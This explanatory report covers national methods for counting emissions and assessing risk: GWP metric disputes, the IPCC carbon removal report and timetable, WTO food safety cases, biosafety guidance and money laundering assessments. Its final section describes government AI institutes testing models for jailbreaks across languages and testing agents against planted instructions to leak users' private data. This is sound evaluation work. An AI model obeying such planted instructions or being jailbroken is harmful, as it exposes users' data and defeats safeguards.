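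Under the Katowice rules, countries should check their estimates of carbon dioxide emissions from fuel against the national fuel supply, but they need not compare their inventories with atmospheric measurements. The 2019 Refinement to the IPCC guidelines explains how to make that comparison, and its use is voluntary.

There are sensible reasons not to make inversions compulsory yet. Much of Africa and the tropics has few stations, so an inversion there would mostly repeat the emissions estimate it started from, and would cost money that a small inventory office could spend on a livestock survey. Inversions that use different weather models can give different results for the same country, and someone would have to choose between them. A national total estimated from atmospheric measurements doesn't show a ministry which of its source estimates is wrong. Governments may also see a foreign estimate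 of their emissions as an accusation. According to EnviroNews Nigeria, the lessons of the first 50 expert reviews are meant to improve later ones while keeping them non-intrusive and respectful of national sovereignty.

These objections are strongest against using inversions to correct a country's figures, in the way that reviewers under the Kyoto Protocol corrected faulty inventories. They are much weaker against asking large emitters with good station coverage to publish a comparison and explain any big difference, beginning with fluorinated gases. Each country would keep its own estimate, and the comparison would help its compilers look for errors.

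Expert reviewers cannot do that job with the documents alone. Two dry countries that each spread a million tonnes of nitrogen and use the 2006 default will both report 4.2 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Their reviewers will find the right factor, the right multiplication and a good reason for using Tier 1. The two reports will agree, but if the newer measurements are right, both figures are double what they should be. A third dry country that spreads the same amount, has measured its own fields and reports 2.1 million tonnes will look like an outlier, and its compilers will have to explain the difference.

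## Disputes over metrics, carbon removal and the IPCC's timetable, 2018–2026

The Katowice rules of 2018 fixed the guidelines and the GWP-100 values that every country must use. Scientists and governments have continued to dispute both, because a GWP value or even a report's title can change what a country appears obliged to do. Since 2024 governments have also argued about the IPCC's timetable, and that dispute nearly left the organisation without a budget for 2027.

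### One herd, three totals

The 100-year period in GWP-100 is a convention. Methane breaks down much faster than carbon dioxide, so a shorter period gives it more weight. The IPCC's 2013 assessment, which supplied the agreed factor of 28, put the factor at 84 over 20 years. The assessment also gave values for the global temperature potential (GTP), which compares how much warming from each gas remains at the end of the period. Most of methane's warming has faded after a century, so its GTP over 100 years is 4.

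The cattle country from the earlier examples emits 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from fuel and 296,000 tonnes of methane from cattle. Without its smaller sources, these are its totals in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent:

| Metric | Factor for methane | Cattle | Fuel | Total | Share from cattle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWP-100 | 28 | 8.3 | 20.0 | 28.3 | 29% |
| GWP-20 | 84 | 24.9 | 20.0 | 44.9 | 55% |
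| GTP-100 | 4 | 1.2 | 20.0 | 21.2 | 6% |

Suppose a neighbouring country emits 28.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, all from coal. Its total is the same in every row, because carbon dioxide always counts as 1. The two countries' totals are equal under GWP-100, but the cattle country's total is 59% higher under GWP-20 and 25% lower under GTP. Brazil, which has one of the world's largest cattle herds, has long argued for GTP.

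The advantage can reverse when governments compare percentage cuts. If a feed additive lowered the methane from cattle by 30%, the country's total would fall by 17% under GWP-20, by 9% under GWP-100 and by less than 2% under GTP. A government that can cut methane cheaply may therefore benefit most from the metric that gives it the highest current total.

### Counting the change in methane

All three metrics multiply this year's methane by a constant, whatever the country emitted before, which makes them a poor guide to warming. If a herd stays the same size for decades, its new methane roughly replaces the old methane that breaks down, so the amount in the air barely changes. But a power station that burns the same amount of coal every year keeps adding to a stock of carbon dioxide that lasts for centuries.

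In 2018 Myles Allen, a climate physicist at Oxford, and his colleagues proposed a method called GWP* ("GWP star"), which responds mainly to changes in methane emissions. In its 2021 version the formula is

warming-equivalent emissions = 4.53 × methane now − 4.25 × methane 20 years ago

with both amounts already converted at GWP-100. Here are three countries with identical cattle emissions today and different pasts:

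| Herd over the past 20 years | Methane then | Methane now | GWP-100 (million tonnes) | GWP* (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 296,000 tonnes | 296,000 tonnes | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Doubled | 148,000 tonnes | 296,000 tonnes | 8.3 | 19.9 |
| Shrank by a fifth | 370,000 tonnes | 296,000 tonnes | 8.3 | −6.5 |

The case for GWP* is that its figures follow temperature much better than those of GWP-100. The IPCC's 2021 assessment found that GWP-100 overstates the warming effect of constant methane emissions by a factor of three to four, and understates the effect of a new source by a factor of four to five over its first 20 years. A herd whose emissions fall by about 0.3% a year adds almost no further warming, and its GWP* figure is close to zero. Under GWP-100, a country aiming for net zero would have to offset all of that herd's methane with removals.

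Joeri Rogelj and Carl-Friedrich Schleussner replied in 2019 that the method becomes unfair when governments apply it to single countries. It takes each country's past emissions as the starting point, which favours those that already had large herds. In the table, the country with the shrinking herd gets a credit that would cancel almost a third of its fuel emissions, although its cattle emit as much as the others'. A poorer country that has only now built up a herd of that size is assigned the highest emissions. Cutting a tonne of methane next year would avoid the same warming in either country.

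GWP* would also be hard to use in an inventory. The formula multiplies the figure from 20 years earlier by more than four, so a 5% error in that figure would change the steady country's estimate of 2.3 million tonnes by 1.8 million. Many developing countries may start their yearly series in 2020, and those that do would have no figure from 20 years earlier until 2040.

Allen's side answers that a metric should describe warming, and that governments should deal with fairness when they set targets. That is reasonable for a global total but less convincing for a national one, because governments would use national totals to judge each other.

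Despite this exchange, more than thirty scientists, including Allen, Rogelj and Schleussner, jointly recommended in 2022 that governments state separate targets for long-lived and short-lived gases. Inventories already make this possible because countries report methane in tonnes as well as within the GWP-100 total. Anyone can recalculate the total with another metric, and the Katowice rules let governments publish a second total alongside the compulsory one.

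A government with separate figures for each gas still has to decide how much methane to cut. In 2019 New Zealand, where farming causes about half of all emissions, set a separate target of cutting methane from livestock and waste by 24–47% by 2050. In 2025 its government announced that it would lower the target to 14–24%, a range meant to keep methane from adding further warming. By then the argument was about the level of the target, which countries are free to choose under the Paris Agreement.

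### A method for taking carbon dioxide back

Some companies now capture carbon dioxide at the chimney before it escapes, and a few remove it from the open air. The guidelines let countries report any sink that people create, but they contain no specific method for direct air capture, according to an IPCC (2024) report on an expert meeting in Vienna. At its January 2024 meeting in Istanbul, the Panel asked its inventory Task Force to write a methodology report on carbon removal and capture by the end of 2027.

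The experts in Vienna drew up six criteria for deciding which technologies to cover. The most demanding, for Tier 1, required that authors could specify a default value from a large enough sample without a known bias, and that compilers could find the activity data in ordinary statistics. The experts rejected fertilising the ocean and burying biomass, but kept direct air capture and two ways of using seawater for further consideration.

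The Task Force took a draft outline to the Panel's session in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025. Governments adopted a revised outline in Lima that October. The table compares the draft, from the IPCC's *Scoping of the Methodology Report on Carbon Dioxide Removal Technologies* (2025), with the adopted decision (IPCC, 2025).

| | Draft for Hangzhou | Outline agreed in Lima |
|---|---|---|
| Label in the title | "Supplement to the 2006 IPCC Guidelines" | "Additional guidance" |
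| Size | Seven volumes | Six volumes |
| Removal from water | A whole volume, on taking carbon dioxide out of waterbodies and on making them more alkaline | One chapter, on water that inland and coastal facilities already process |
| Where captured carbon dioxide came from | Guidance on reporting fossil, biomass and atmospheric sources separately | No explicit instruction |
| How long it stays stored | Short-term and long-term storage | "Use and life time" |

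### "Supplement" or "additional guidance"

India, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Algeria objected to the word "supplement" and wanted a standalone report, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). Norway, Britain, the Netherlands and others wanted to call it an update to the existing guidelines, to keep the two consistent.

The label matters because the Katowice rules extend to any later version or refinement of the 2006 guidelines that the CMA agrees to. A note in the draft also defined "2006 IPCC Guidelines" to include the Wetlands Supplement and the 2019 Refinement, neither of which the CMA has made compulsory. A government that accepted a supplement to the guidelines under that definition might later have had to argue that it had not accepted the other two reports as well. This is probably part of why some governments resisted the wording.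 The agreed note lists all three reports as the reference for national inventories but does not define the 2006 guidelines to include the other two.

The other side lost little from the change of title, because under both versions the new report will not revise or replace the 2006 guidelines and compilers will use the two together. In Hangzhou, delegates agreed on the title and the outline of the first five volumes.

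The changes on the source and storage of carbon dioxide could affect reported emissions more. Suppose a coal plant in one country captures 1 million tonnes and sells it to a firm abroad that makes jet fuel from it. Airlines burn the fuel within months, releasing the carbon dioxide. If the first country deducts the million tonnes as captured and the second treats the fuel as carbon-neutral, neither inventory includes it. Belgium and Switzerland wanted the guidance to specify whether carbon dioxide came from fossil fuels or from plants, and Saudi Arabia and Algeria opposed this. The Lima outline still includes an instruction to track captured carbon dioxide to its use, so authors can address the problem, but it no longer includes one to separate the sources.

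### What to do about the ocean

Seawater contains dissolved carbon dioxide. If an operator strips some of it out, the water takes up more from the air. Adding ground limestone or another alkaline material has a similar effect, because it converts the dissolved gas into bicarbonate. Either way, the air loses carbon dioxide only later, while currents carry the treated water away, perhaps out of the country's jurisdiction. Nobody can meter that uptake directly, so scientists have to model it.

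France, Germany, Belgium and others opposed a volume on these methods in Hangzhou because the technology was immature and might harm marine life. Saudi Arabia replied that feasibility and environmental effects were outside the scope of a report on measurement. That is partly right, since the guidelines tell countries how to count emissions from coal without endorsing coal. But governments can also use a removal factor to claim progress towards their targets, so publishing one too early could give them credit for removals that never happened.

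The expert evidence was also in dispute. Takeshi Enoki, the Task Force's co-chair, said the authors had found that direct removal from water met the criteria. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, said experts at the scoping meeting had judged it impossible to measure and verify removals in open water.

The contact group in Hangzhou came up with two options, which the IPCC's revised scoping paper (2025) carried forward to Lima. One limited the guidance to closed systems and sent everything else to an appendix on future methods. The other kept the full volume and added a footnote that the guidance did not prejudge harm to marine ecosystems. The Netherlands suggested waiting until governments had reviewed drafts of the next climate assessment, which would cover effectiveness and environmental impacts. Saudi Arabia called this a worrying precedent. A last compromise, which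 would have moved only alkalinity to an appendix, failed when France, Austria and Germany objected.

In Lima, governments accepted the single chapter on water that facilities already process, such as water in desalination plants. Supporters of ocean carbon removal also obtained an expert meeting on alkalinity and direct ocean capture, and a commitment to update the report as needed in the IPCC's next cycle. *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport, 2025) describes the expert meeting as central to the compromise.

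The narrower chapter is easier to write because a plant can measure the gas it strips out, but some difficulty remains. If a desalination plant extracts 10,000 tonnes from its water, the air has lost that amount only once the discharged water has reabsorbed it, which may take decades if the water sinks first. The chapter will have to specify how much of the 10,000 tonnes a country may report, and in which year.

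More than 150 experts met in Rome in April 2026 to begin writing. The IPCC (2026) planned four author meetings and two rounds of review, one by experts and one by both experts and governments. The first draft was under review in November. Drafts remain confidential until the Panel accepts the report, which it is due to consider at the end of 2027.

### The date of the next assessment

The delegates in Lima also failed that week to settle a dispute over when governments would approve the reports of the IPCC's three working groups, which assess the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. The groups' co-chairs had proposed approving all three between May and July 2028, a few months before the Paris Agreement's second global stocktake in November. Governments usually agree on such schedules within minutes.

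India proposed July 2028 for the first report, December 2028 for the second and April 2029 for the third. Its representative argued that the stocktake is external to the IPCC and that no IPCC rule requires reports to meet the stocktake's deadline. Kenya said that a realistic timeline was "a great equalizer". Researchers in poorer countries need time to publish work that the reports can assess, and ministries with only a few climate officials struggle to review hundreds of pages of one report while the next arrives. South Africa, China and Saudi Arabia made similar arguments.

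On the other side, European governments, small island states and many of the least developed countries wanted the stocktake to use current science. Without new reports, negotiators in 2028 would depend largely on assessments from 2021 and 2022. Australia pointed out that countries with little climate research of their own need the IPCC's work to take part in negotiations. The co-chairs warned that a longer cycle could drive away volunteer authors, and Sweden noted that a longer cycle would give authors more literature to read.

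Many small island states preferred the faster schedule despite having some of the smallest delegations, so it is hard to believe that staffing explains all the demands for delay. Oil interests do not easily explain the positions of Kenya and South Africa, which are not major oil exporters and whose worries about reviews are plausible. Bart van den Hurk, a working group co-chair, has said he suspects deliberate delay, according to Nieuws.nl's *IPCC bereikt akkoord over budget voor 2027* (2026). He may be right about only some governments.

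The problem got worse when the Hangzhou session overran by more than 30 hours, because many of the smallest delegations had gone home before the final decisions. Both camps claimed to be defending the participation of poorer countries.

In Lima the co-chairs offered longer reviews and two-month gaps between approval sessions. Chile, Malaysia, New Zealand and many others accepted, but India and Saudi Arabia still wanted to finish in 2029. Delegates could not agree on giving a range of dates either. The Panel authorised the working groups' activities for 2026 only, although Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had earlier described moving forward one year at a time as everyone's worst option.

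The same governments had just settled the argument about the ocean because the issue could be split. The report could cover water inside a plant and leave the open sea for later, and the demand for a default value gave them a technical reason for drawing the line there. The camps were also less fixed, since India sided with the Europeans against the separate volume on water after siding with Saudi Arabia against the word "supplement". The date was harder to divide because the report would either be ready for the stocktake or not, and a two-month concession meant little to governments that wanted another year.

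The dispute narrowed a little. By October 2026 the countries seeking delay were asking to postpone only the reports on impacts and on limiting warming to 2029, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). They would apparently accept a physical science report in 2028. But the two reports they wanted to postpone also cover adaptation, finance and loss and damage, which matter most to the least developed countries.

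### The American exit and the 2027 budget

The United States had stayed away from the Hangzhou session, the first IPCC session it had missed. In January 2026 the United States, the IPCC's biggest funder, left the organisation. The secretariat had already reported a gap of 1.7 million Swiss francs for 2025 in the IPCC's trust fund, which governments pay into voluntarily, and contributions were falling faster each year. The inventory Task Force is probably less exposed to the loss of funding than the working groups because its support unit is based in Japan.

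The argument over dates spread to the budget, since paying for authors' meetings in a given year implies a schedule. In Lima, Saudi Arabia objected even to "noting" the budget forecasts for 2027 and 2028. The Panel settled the objection by adding a footnote that noting them did not prejudice later decisions on activities.

The Panel met in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October 2026, and governments failed for the sixth time in a row since 2024 to agree on the timetable. Zambia suggested keeping to 2028 while avoiding overlapping reviews and giving developing countries more support, and Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo took similar positions. The meeting overran, delegates from poorer countries had to leave, and Skea suspended the session with the timetable and the budget both unresolved. The least developed countries supported the suspension because they did not want others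 to decide without them.

The dispute resurfaced at the climate summit in Antalya in November. Kenya, with China's support, asked for more time and resources for scientists from developing countries, while the European Union and small island states wanted no delay, according to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026). A failure to pass the budget could also have disrupted the carbon removal report, which still needed a year of work.

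The session resumed online on 1 December, and early on 4 December governments agreed a budget of about 10 million Swiss francs. La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos* cites a French diplomatic source as saying that the countries opposed to the 2028 date had first proposed a partial budget, which would have restricted the IPCC's work. They dropped the idea after China joined the majority.

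The agreement lets work continue on every planned report, according to Down To Earth (2026). But governments postponed funding for some of the meetings needed for the main assessment, according to UA.News' *Климатическая группа ООН отложила финансирование ключевых встреч* (2026), citing Climate Home News. Governments will return to the timetable in Singapore in March 2027, 14 months before the co-chairs' first proposed date for approving the physical science report.

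## Agreed methods for national risk assessment in food safety, biosafety and financial crime, 1995–2026

Since the 1990s, governments have also agreed on methods for assessing harm that may never happen. These are closer than the inventory methods to what an AI risk assessment would have to do. A country that restricts a food import on health grounds must be able to point to a risk assessment. Most countries must assess the risks of a genetically modified crop before they let it in, and nearly all have promised to assess how criminals could launder money through their economies.

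### Food: a duty to assess and a free choice of protection

The World Trade Organization (WTO) began work in 1995. Article 5.1 of its *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (the SPS agreement) obliges members to base their food, animal and plant health measures on a risk assessment, "taking into account" the techniques of the relevant international organisations. For food safety, that organisation is the Codex Alimentarius Commission, in which governments adopt food standards under two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO). Independent scientists do the assessments behind many of these standards, and those who assess additives and veterinary drugs sit on the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA).

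If a government adopts a Codex standard in full, the WTO presumes that its measure is lawful. The government can also adopt only parts of the standard, or aim for more protection than the standard gives, if it has a risk assessment to support this. If another WTO member asks why it departed from the standard, it must explain. This resembles the "use it or explain" rule for emissions inventories, except that a dissatisfied trading partner can bring a WTO dispute over the explanation.

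The agreement lets each country decide how much risk it will accept. The main limit is Article 5.5, which bars a country from setting arbitrarily different levels of protection in comparable situations if the result is discrimination or a disguised trade barrier.

### Hormones in beef

The European Communities, now part of the EU, banned meat from cattle fattened with growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained to the WTO, and its Appellate Body, which hears appeals on points of law, ruled in January 1998. Codex had by then adopted standards for five of the six hormones, by 33 votes to 29.

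The appeal judges rejected a lower panel's finding that Europe's rules must conform to the Codex standards unless Europe could justify an exception. Codex standards are recommendations, and the judges would not assume, without much clearer wording, that governments had made them binding. Since a country has a right to choose a higher level of protection, the complaining country must first show that something is wrong with the measure.

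The judges also read "risk assessment" fairly broadly. They set no minimum size of risk, and they let a government rely on another country's assessment or on the views of a minority of qualified scientists. They found that the treaty did not support the panel's distinction between risk assessment as science and risk management as policy. An assessment could therefore cover matters that no laboratory can measure, such as how well inspectors do their work, because it concerns the world "where people live and work and die". But the risk had to be ascertainable, since science can never completely rule out harm from any substance. The assessment also had to reasonably support the measure.

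Europe lost on the last point. Some of the reports it submitted found the hormones safe when farmers used them properly. Others dealt with the cancer risk from hormones in general and did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert, Dr Lucier, estimated that of every million women, 110,000 would get breast cancer, one of them from eating such meat. The judges calculated that this could mean up to 371 cases in an EU of 371 million people, or about half that if the estimate applies only to women. But they gave his estimate little weight because he had not studied the residues himself.

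The ruling allowed the EU to aim for no added risk, as long as it had studied the specific risk it wanted to avoid. The EU commissioned more studies and kept its ban, and from 1999 the United States and Canada charged extra duties on European goods. In a follow-up case in 2008, the Appellate Body told panels to check that the science came from a respected source and was coherently reasoned, without deciding whether it was correct. The Appellate Body did not settle whether the ban was lawful. In 2009 the United States and the EU agreed to give hormone-free beef more access to the European market.

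Scholars disagree about how far the judges intruded on national choices. *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* defends their approach as rather sensitive, but acknowledges that the treaty is unclear about whether cultural, economic or political factors belong in the assessment.

### Salmon from Canada

Australia had barred fresh, chilled and frozen salmon since 1975 to keep out fish diseases. When Canada challenged the ban, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that an assessment of this kind of risk must do three things:

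1. Identify the diseases the country wants to keep out and the damage they could do.
2. Evaluate how likely each disease is to enter and spread, and the likely consequences.
3. Evaluate that likelihood again under each measure the country might take.

Suppose Australia imported 500 consignments of salmon a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing a disease. It could expect one outbreak every 20 years. If gutting the fish first cut the chance to 1 in 1,000,000, it could expect one every 2,000 years. The government might still refuse the salmon, because the judges accepted that a country may choose "zero risk" as its level of protection, but it would have to compare the two risks, in numbers or in words.

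Australia's 1996 report covered 24 diseases, but in places it made only vague statements that harm was possible. The judges said that "some" evaluation of likelihood was not enough and that gaps in knowledge did not excuse a weaker one. The test was stricter than the one Europe had faced over beef, because the treaty requires an evaluation of the "likelihood" of a disease spreading but only of the "potential" for harm from substances in food.

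The judges could not tell Australia how much risk to accept, so they looked at the risks it accepted from other fish imports. Australia let in frozen herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which the evidence suggested were at least as dangerous as the salmon. A 1995 draft of Australia's report had recommended admitting the salmon under certain conditions, but the final version reversed this without explanation. The lower panel suspected pressure from Australia's salmon industry. The Appellate Body upheld the panel's finding that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade.

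According to Taylor, Australia lifted the ban in July 1999 and issued new import rules. Canada challenged those too, but a panel accepted all but one provision as based on proper risk analysis. The common method worked as intended here, because Australia did a better assessment and still set its own conditions.

### A scientific standard by two votes

Ractopamine is a feed additive that keeps pigs lean. JECFA assessed it in the usual four steps of identifying the harm, finding a safe dose, estimating how much people eat, and comparing the two. High doses make the heart beat faster. In a study of volunteers, 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight had no effect. JECFA divided this by a safety factor of 50 to get a daily limit of about 1 microgram per kilogram, or 60 micrograms for a 60 kg adult.

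3tres3's *UN food safety body sets limits on ractopamine* gives the proposed maximum residues as 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. Someone who ate 300 grams of muscle, 100 grams of liver and 50 grams of kidney in a day, all at the limit, would take in 11.5 micrograms of ractopamine, about a fifth of the safe amount.

The safety factor in the calculation is partly a judgement about how careful to be. The study had only six volunteers, and in 2009 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was too weak a basis for a safe limit. But USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), the American account of the decisive meeting, describes the scientific issues as largely resolved and the opposition as mainly about consumer concerns. The United States wanted to export this meat, so its description is not neutral. When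 Codex failed to agree in 2011, the American trade office (USTR) and agriculture department blamed "political considerations" in a joint statement.

In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote on the ractopamine limits, and the EU asked for a secret ballot. Delegates agreed to the secret ballot by 92 to 41, voted 68 to 64 to go ahead, and adopted the limits by 69 to 67. If one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have been tied and the limits would have failed. The EU and eight countries recorded reservations. Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reports that EU farm ministers deplored the decision and stressed that imports of meat produced with ractopamine were still prohibited.

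Codex standards are voluntary, but the vote meant that a country banning ractopamine pork was now departing from an international standard. In a WTO dispute, it would need a risk assessment good enough to justify that departure, and consumer concerns alone would probably not suffice.

At the same meeting the EU and others opposed even asking JECFA to assess another growth promoter, zilpaterol, because the EU would block the resulting limits anyway. Codex followed legal advice and put the drug on JECFA's list. By 2023 JECFA had completed the assessment, and the Commission's chair, Steve Wearne, had members discuss the science before the policy. According to USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023), consultations with about 90 members had raised no new scientific objections, and the Commission reconfirmed that JECFA's assessment was sound. It then debated policy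 at length. Britain suggested a footnote that might let countries opt out, and the EU wanted to stop the process one step short of adoption. Neither proposal won consensus, so the delegates voted.

| Codex vote | For | Against | Abstentions | Share of votes cast in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth hormones, 1995 | 33 | 29 | 7 | 53% |
| Ractopamine, 2012 | 69 | 67 | 7 | 51% |
| Zilpaterol, 2023 | 88 | 49 | 11 | 64% |

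Forty-nine governments voted against limits whose scientific basis the Commission had just accepted. Considering the scientific basis separately from the limits showed that most of the remaining dispute was about whether farmers should use growth promoters at all, though it did not bring agreement.

Codex made all its other decisions on standards at that session by consensus, including those on more than 400 pesticide limits. It has continued to work on contested questions of risk, and in July 2026 it adopted guidelines for precautionary allergen labels (such as "may contain nuts"). *Codex Adopts Internationally Harmonized Precautionary Allergen Labeling at CAC49* (Henderson, 2026) describes the guidelines as risk-based.

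### Genetically modified organisms

The Biosafety Clearing-House, an information service for governments, notes that the SPS agreement may also apply to living modified organisms, such as seeds or fish with altered genes. Another treaty, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, deals specifically with these organisms. Governments adopted it in 2000, and it has more than 170 parties, but the United States, Canada and Argentina, all large exporters of modified crops, never joined.

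The negotiators wrote the method into the treaty itself, as Annex III. The assessor has to:

1. identify new characteristics of the organism that could harm biodiversity or human health;
2. evaluate how likely the harm is, given how far the environment will be exposed;
3. evaluate the consequences;
4. estimate the overall risk from the two;
5. recommend whether the risk is acceptable or manageable;
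6. deal with uncertainty by asking for more information, managing the risk or monitoring the organism.

The method is binding, because a party deciding whether to let such an organism into its environment must base the decision on an assessment of this kind. But the steps are very general. Annex III sets no thresholds, prescribes no experiments and has no equivalent of the IPCC's default values. The fifth step also requires a value judgement, since no experiment can determine what is "acceptable". The treaty allows a government to refuse an import when the science is uncertain, and to consider some social and economic effects, especially those on indigenous and local communities.

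These freedoms did not protect several EU countries that had banned genetically modified crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's handling of these crops at the WTO, and in 2006 a panel ruled that the national bans were not based on risk assessments. The EU's own scientific committees had already found the products safe. The panel declined to apply the Cartagena Protocol because the complaining countries were not parties to it.

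### Guidance that the parties would not endorse

Annex III is short, so in 2008 the parties set up an expert group, supported by an online forum, to write detailed guidance. The group wrote a step-by-step guide to Annex III for assessors, with added chapters on harder cases, including modified trees, modified mosquitoes and crops with several inserted traits.

In Cancún in December 2016, the parties took note of the result as a voluntary document but did not endorse it. Critics thought it was too complicated and asked for more than Annex III required. Brazil and other countries with working approval systems had little need of it and had reason to worry that importers would treat an endorsed text as the standard and demand extra studies. Countries with few trained assessors had the most to gain from endorsement, because they could have cited an agreed text when a company disputed their questions.

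The disagreement was partly about values. Investigating more possible harms makes an assessment more thorough, but it also delays crops that may be harmless. How many questions to ask before approving a crop depends on whether a government is more concerned about approving a harmful crop or delaying a harmless one.

The parties then tried a narrower approach. In Egypt in 2018 they agreed on criteria for choosing subjects that need guidance and told experts to look at modified fish and engineered gene drives. An ordinary gene passes from one parent to about half the offspring. A gene drive copies itself so that nearly all the offspring inherit it. If carriers make up a share *p* of a population, the drive works perfectly, mating is random and the gene does no harm to its carriers, then after *n* generations

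share of carriers = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(2^*n*)

If 1% of a population carries a perfectly efficient gene drive, carriers reach 72% after seven generations and nearly 100% after ten, which can take less than a year in mosquitoes. Real drives are less efficient, and some are designed to reduce the population. A field trial of a modified crop can be fenced off and stopped, but a successful gene drive could spread into countries that were not consulted. Annex III's ideas of a defined receiving environment and a single deciding government therefore fit gene drives badly.

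In 2022 the parties to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety commissioned guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives, with a focus on mosquitoes. They welcomed the finished text as voluntary guidance in Cali in 2024. It helps assessors choose what to examine, but each government makes the final decision.

A government can also stop work that its own regulator has approved. In August 2025 the project Target Malaria released genetically modified mosquitoes without a gene drive in Burkina Faso. The national biosafety agency had approved the release, but the government stopped the project within days.

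### Money laundering: everyone assesses, few agree on what

Governments founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, the disguising of criminal profits as legal income. More than 200 countries and territories have committed themselves to its forty recommendations, which are not a treaty. Since 2012, the FATF has called on each country, under Recommendation 1, to identify, assess and understand its money laundering risks, and to put more effort where the risks are higher. It later extended this recommendation to the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

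The FATF's 2013 guidance treats risk as a combination of threat, vulnerability and consequence. The threat is the criminals and their profits. The vulnerability is whatever they can exploit, such as rules that let lawyers set up companies without asking who owns them. The consequence is the resulting harm, for instance to banks or house prices. Because consequences are hard to estimate, the guidance lets countries concentrate on threats and vulnerabilities. Countries may choose their own procedure, and the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund each offer one.

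Officials from other countries then judge the result in a *mutual evaluation*. They read the country's laws and reports, spend a few weeks there interviewing ministries, police and banks, and write a report that the FATF's members discuss and adopt. The country gets one rating for whether its rules meet Recommendation 1 and another for how well it understands its risks in practice. The evaluators start from the country's own assessment. They need not accept its conclusions, but they are supposed to check whether these are reasonable rather than redo the assessment.

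A country with poor overall ratings can end up on the FATF's public "grey list", and foreign banks may then treat its customers with more suspicion. This gives governments a strong reason to produce an assessment but less reason to make it accurate, since nobody knows the true amount of laundered money and so nobody can check the assessment against it.

In *National Assessments of Money Laundering Risks* (2022), a World Bank study, Joras Ferwerda and Peter Reuter examined the risk assessments of eight wealthy countries: Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. They concluded that few if any of the assessments were adequate and that the countries had not settled even the basic question of what "risk" meant.

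Suppose that criminals pass 1 billion euros a year through banks that handle 1,000 billion, and 100 million through art dealers who handle 1 billion. An assessor who measured the volume of criminal money would find banks ten times as risky as art dealers, while one who measured its share of each sector's business would find art dealers a hundred times as risky as banks, at 10% against 0.1%. A third might allow for existing controls and rate the banks lowest because they are well supervised. All three could publish their ratings as "high", "medium" and "low", and a reader would learn very little by comparing them.

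Ferwerda and Reuter also found that most of the assessments relied on expert opinion but did not use established methods to collect it, such as the formal interviews the IPCC recommends. Some countries misread reports of suspicious transactions, which banks and other firms must send to the authorities. The number of reports reflects how diligently firms report at least as much as it reflects crime. If banks file 90,000 reports and jewellers file ten, the jewellers may be honest, or they may be failing to report suspicious transactions.

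A likely reason for this result is that the FATF made the assessment compulsory without fixing its unit or procedure, so evaluators could more easily confirm that a country had an assessment than judge whether it was right. A lack of resources doesn't explain the result, because these were rich countries with experienced officials.

The FATF published new guidance on national assessments in November 2024. In February 2025 it revised Recommendation 1 to encourage simpler checks where risks are lower, so that poor people are not shut out of banking. A government can now more readily let banks open small savings accounts with fewer documents if it rates those accounts as low risk. Its choice to rate them by volume, by the share that criminals use or by existing controls will affect who can get one.

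## Shared methods for assessing AI risk that already exist, 2023–2026

Governments and international organisations have developed several methods that cover part of a national AI risk assessment. No international rule requires governments to carry out such an assessment, whereas the FATF's Recommendation 1 requires one for money laundering. Some of the methods assess an AI model, the trained program behind products such as chatbots. Others assess one use of AI, a company's procedures, or a country's laws and institutions. The methods also differ in whether two assessors would reach similar results.

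### Joint tests of AI models

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, formed a network of government AI institutes in 2024, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "AI Safety Institutes" from the name. The mandate changed along with the name, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

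The network began with a trial run, mainly so that the teams could learn how to run a test together. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three public question sets on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. The sets covered school arithmetic, reading comprehension and general knowledge in fourteen languages. Singapore AISI acknowledges that the first two were probably too easy to reveal much about a modern model.

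Next, the institutes checked whether a model's safeguards work outside English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated 699 English prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and *jailbreaking* (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) into the other nine languages. A third AI model judged each answer, and then people fluent in the language judged it. Safeguards in other languages were slightly weaker than in English, though generally within 10–15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest.

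One difficulty was deciding which answers counted as safe. In Cantonese, Malay and Telugu, among others, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, they avoided blunt refusals, which would be impolite. Some annotators changed their own verdict when they read the same prompt a second time, so two countries could not expect to agree perfectly either.

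In 2025 nine members tested AI *agents*, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as email or a web browser. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, all about fraud or leaks of sensitive information. To pass, the agent had to refuse criminal requests. In other tasks the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained planted instructions to send away the user's private data, and the agent had to ignore them. Some requests were careless, such as asking the agent to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

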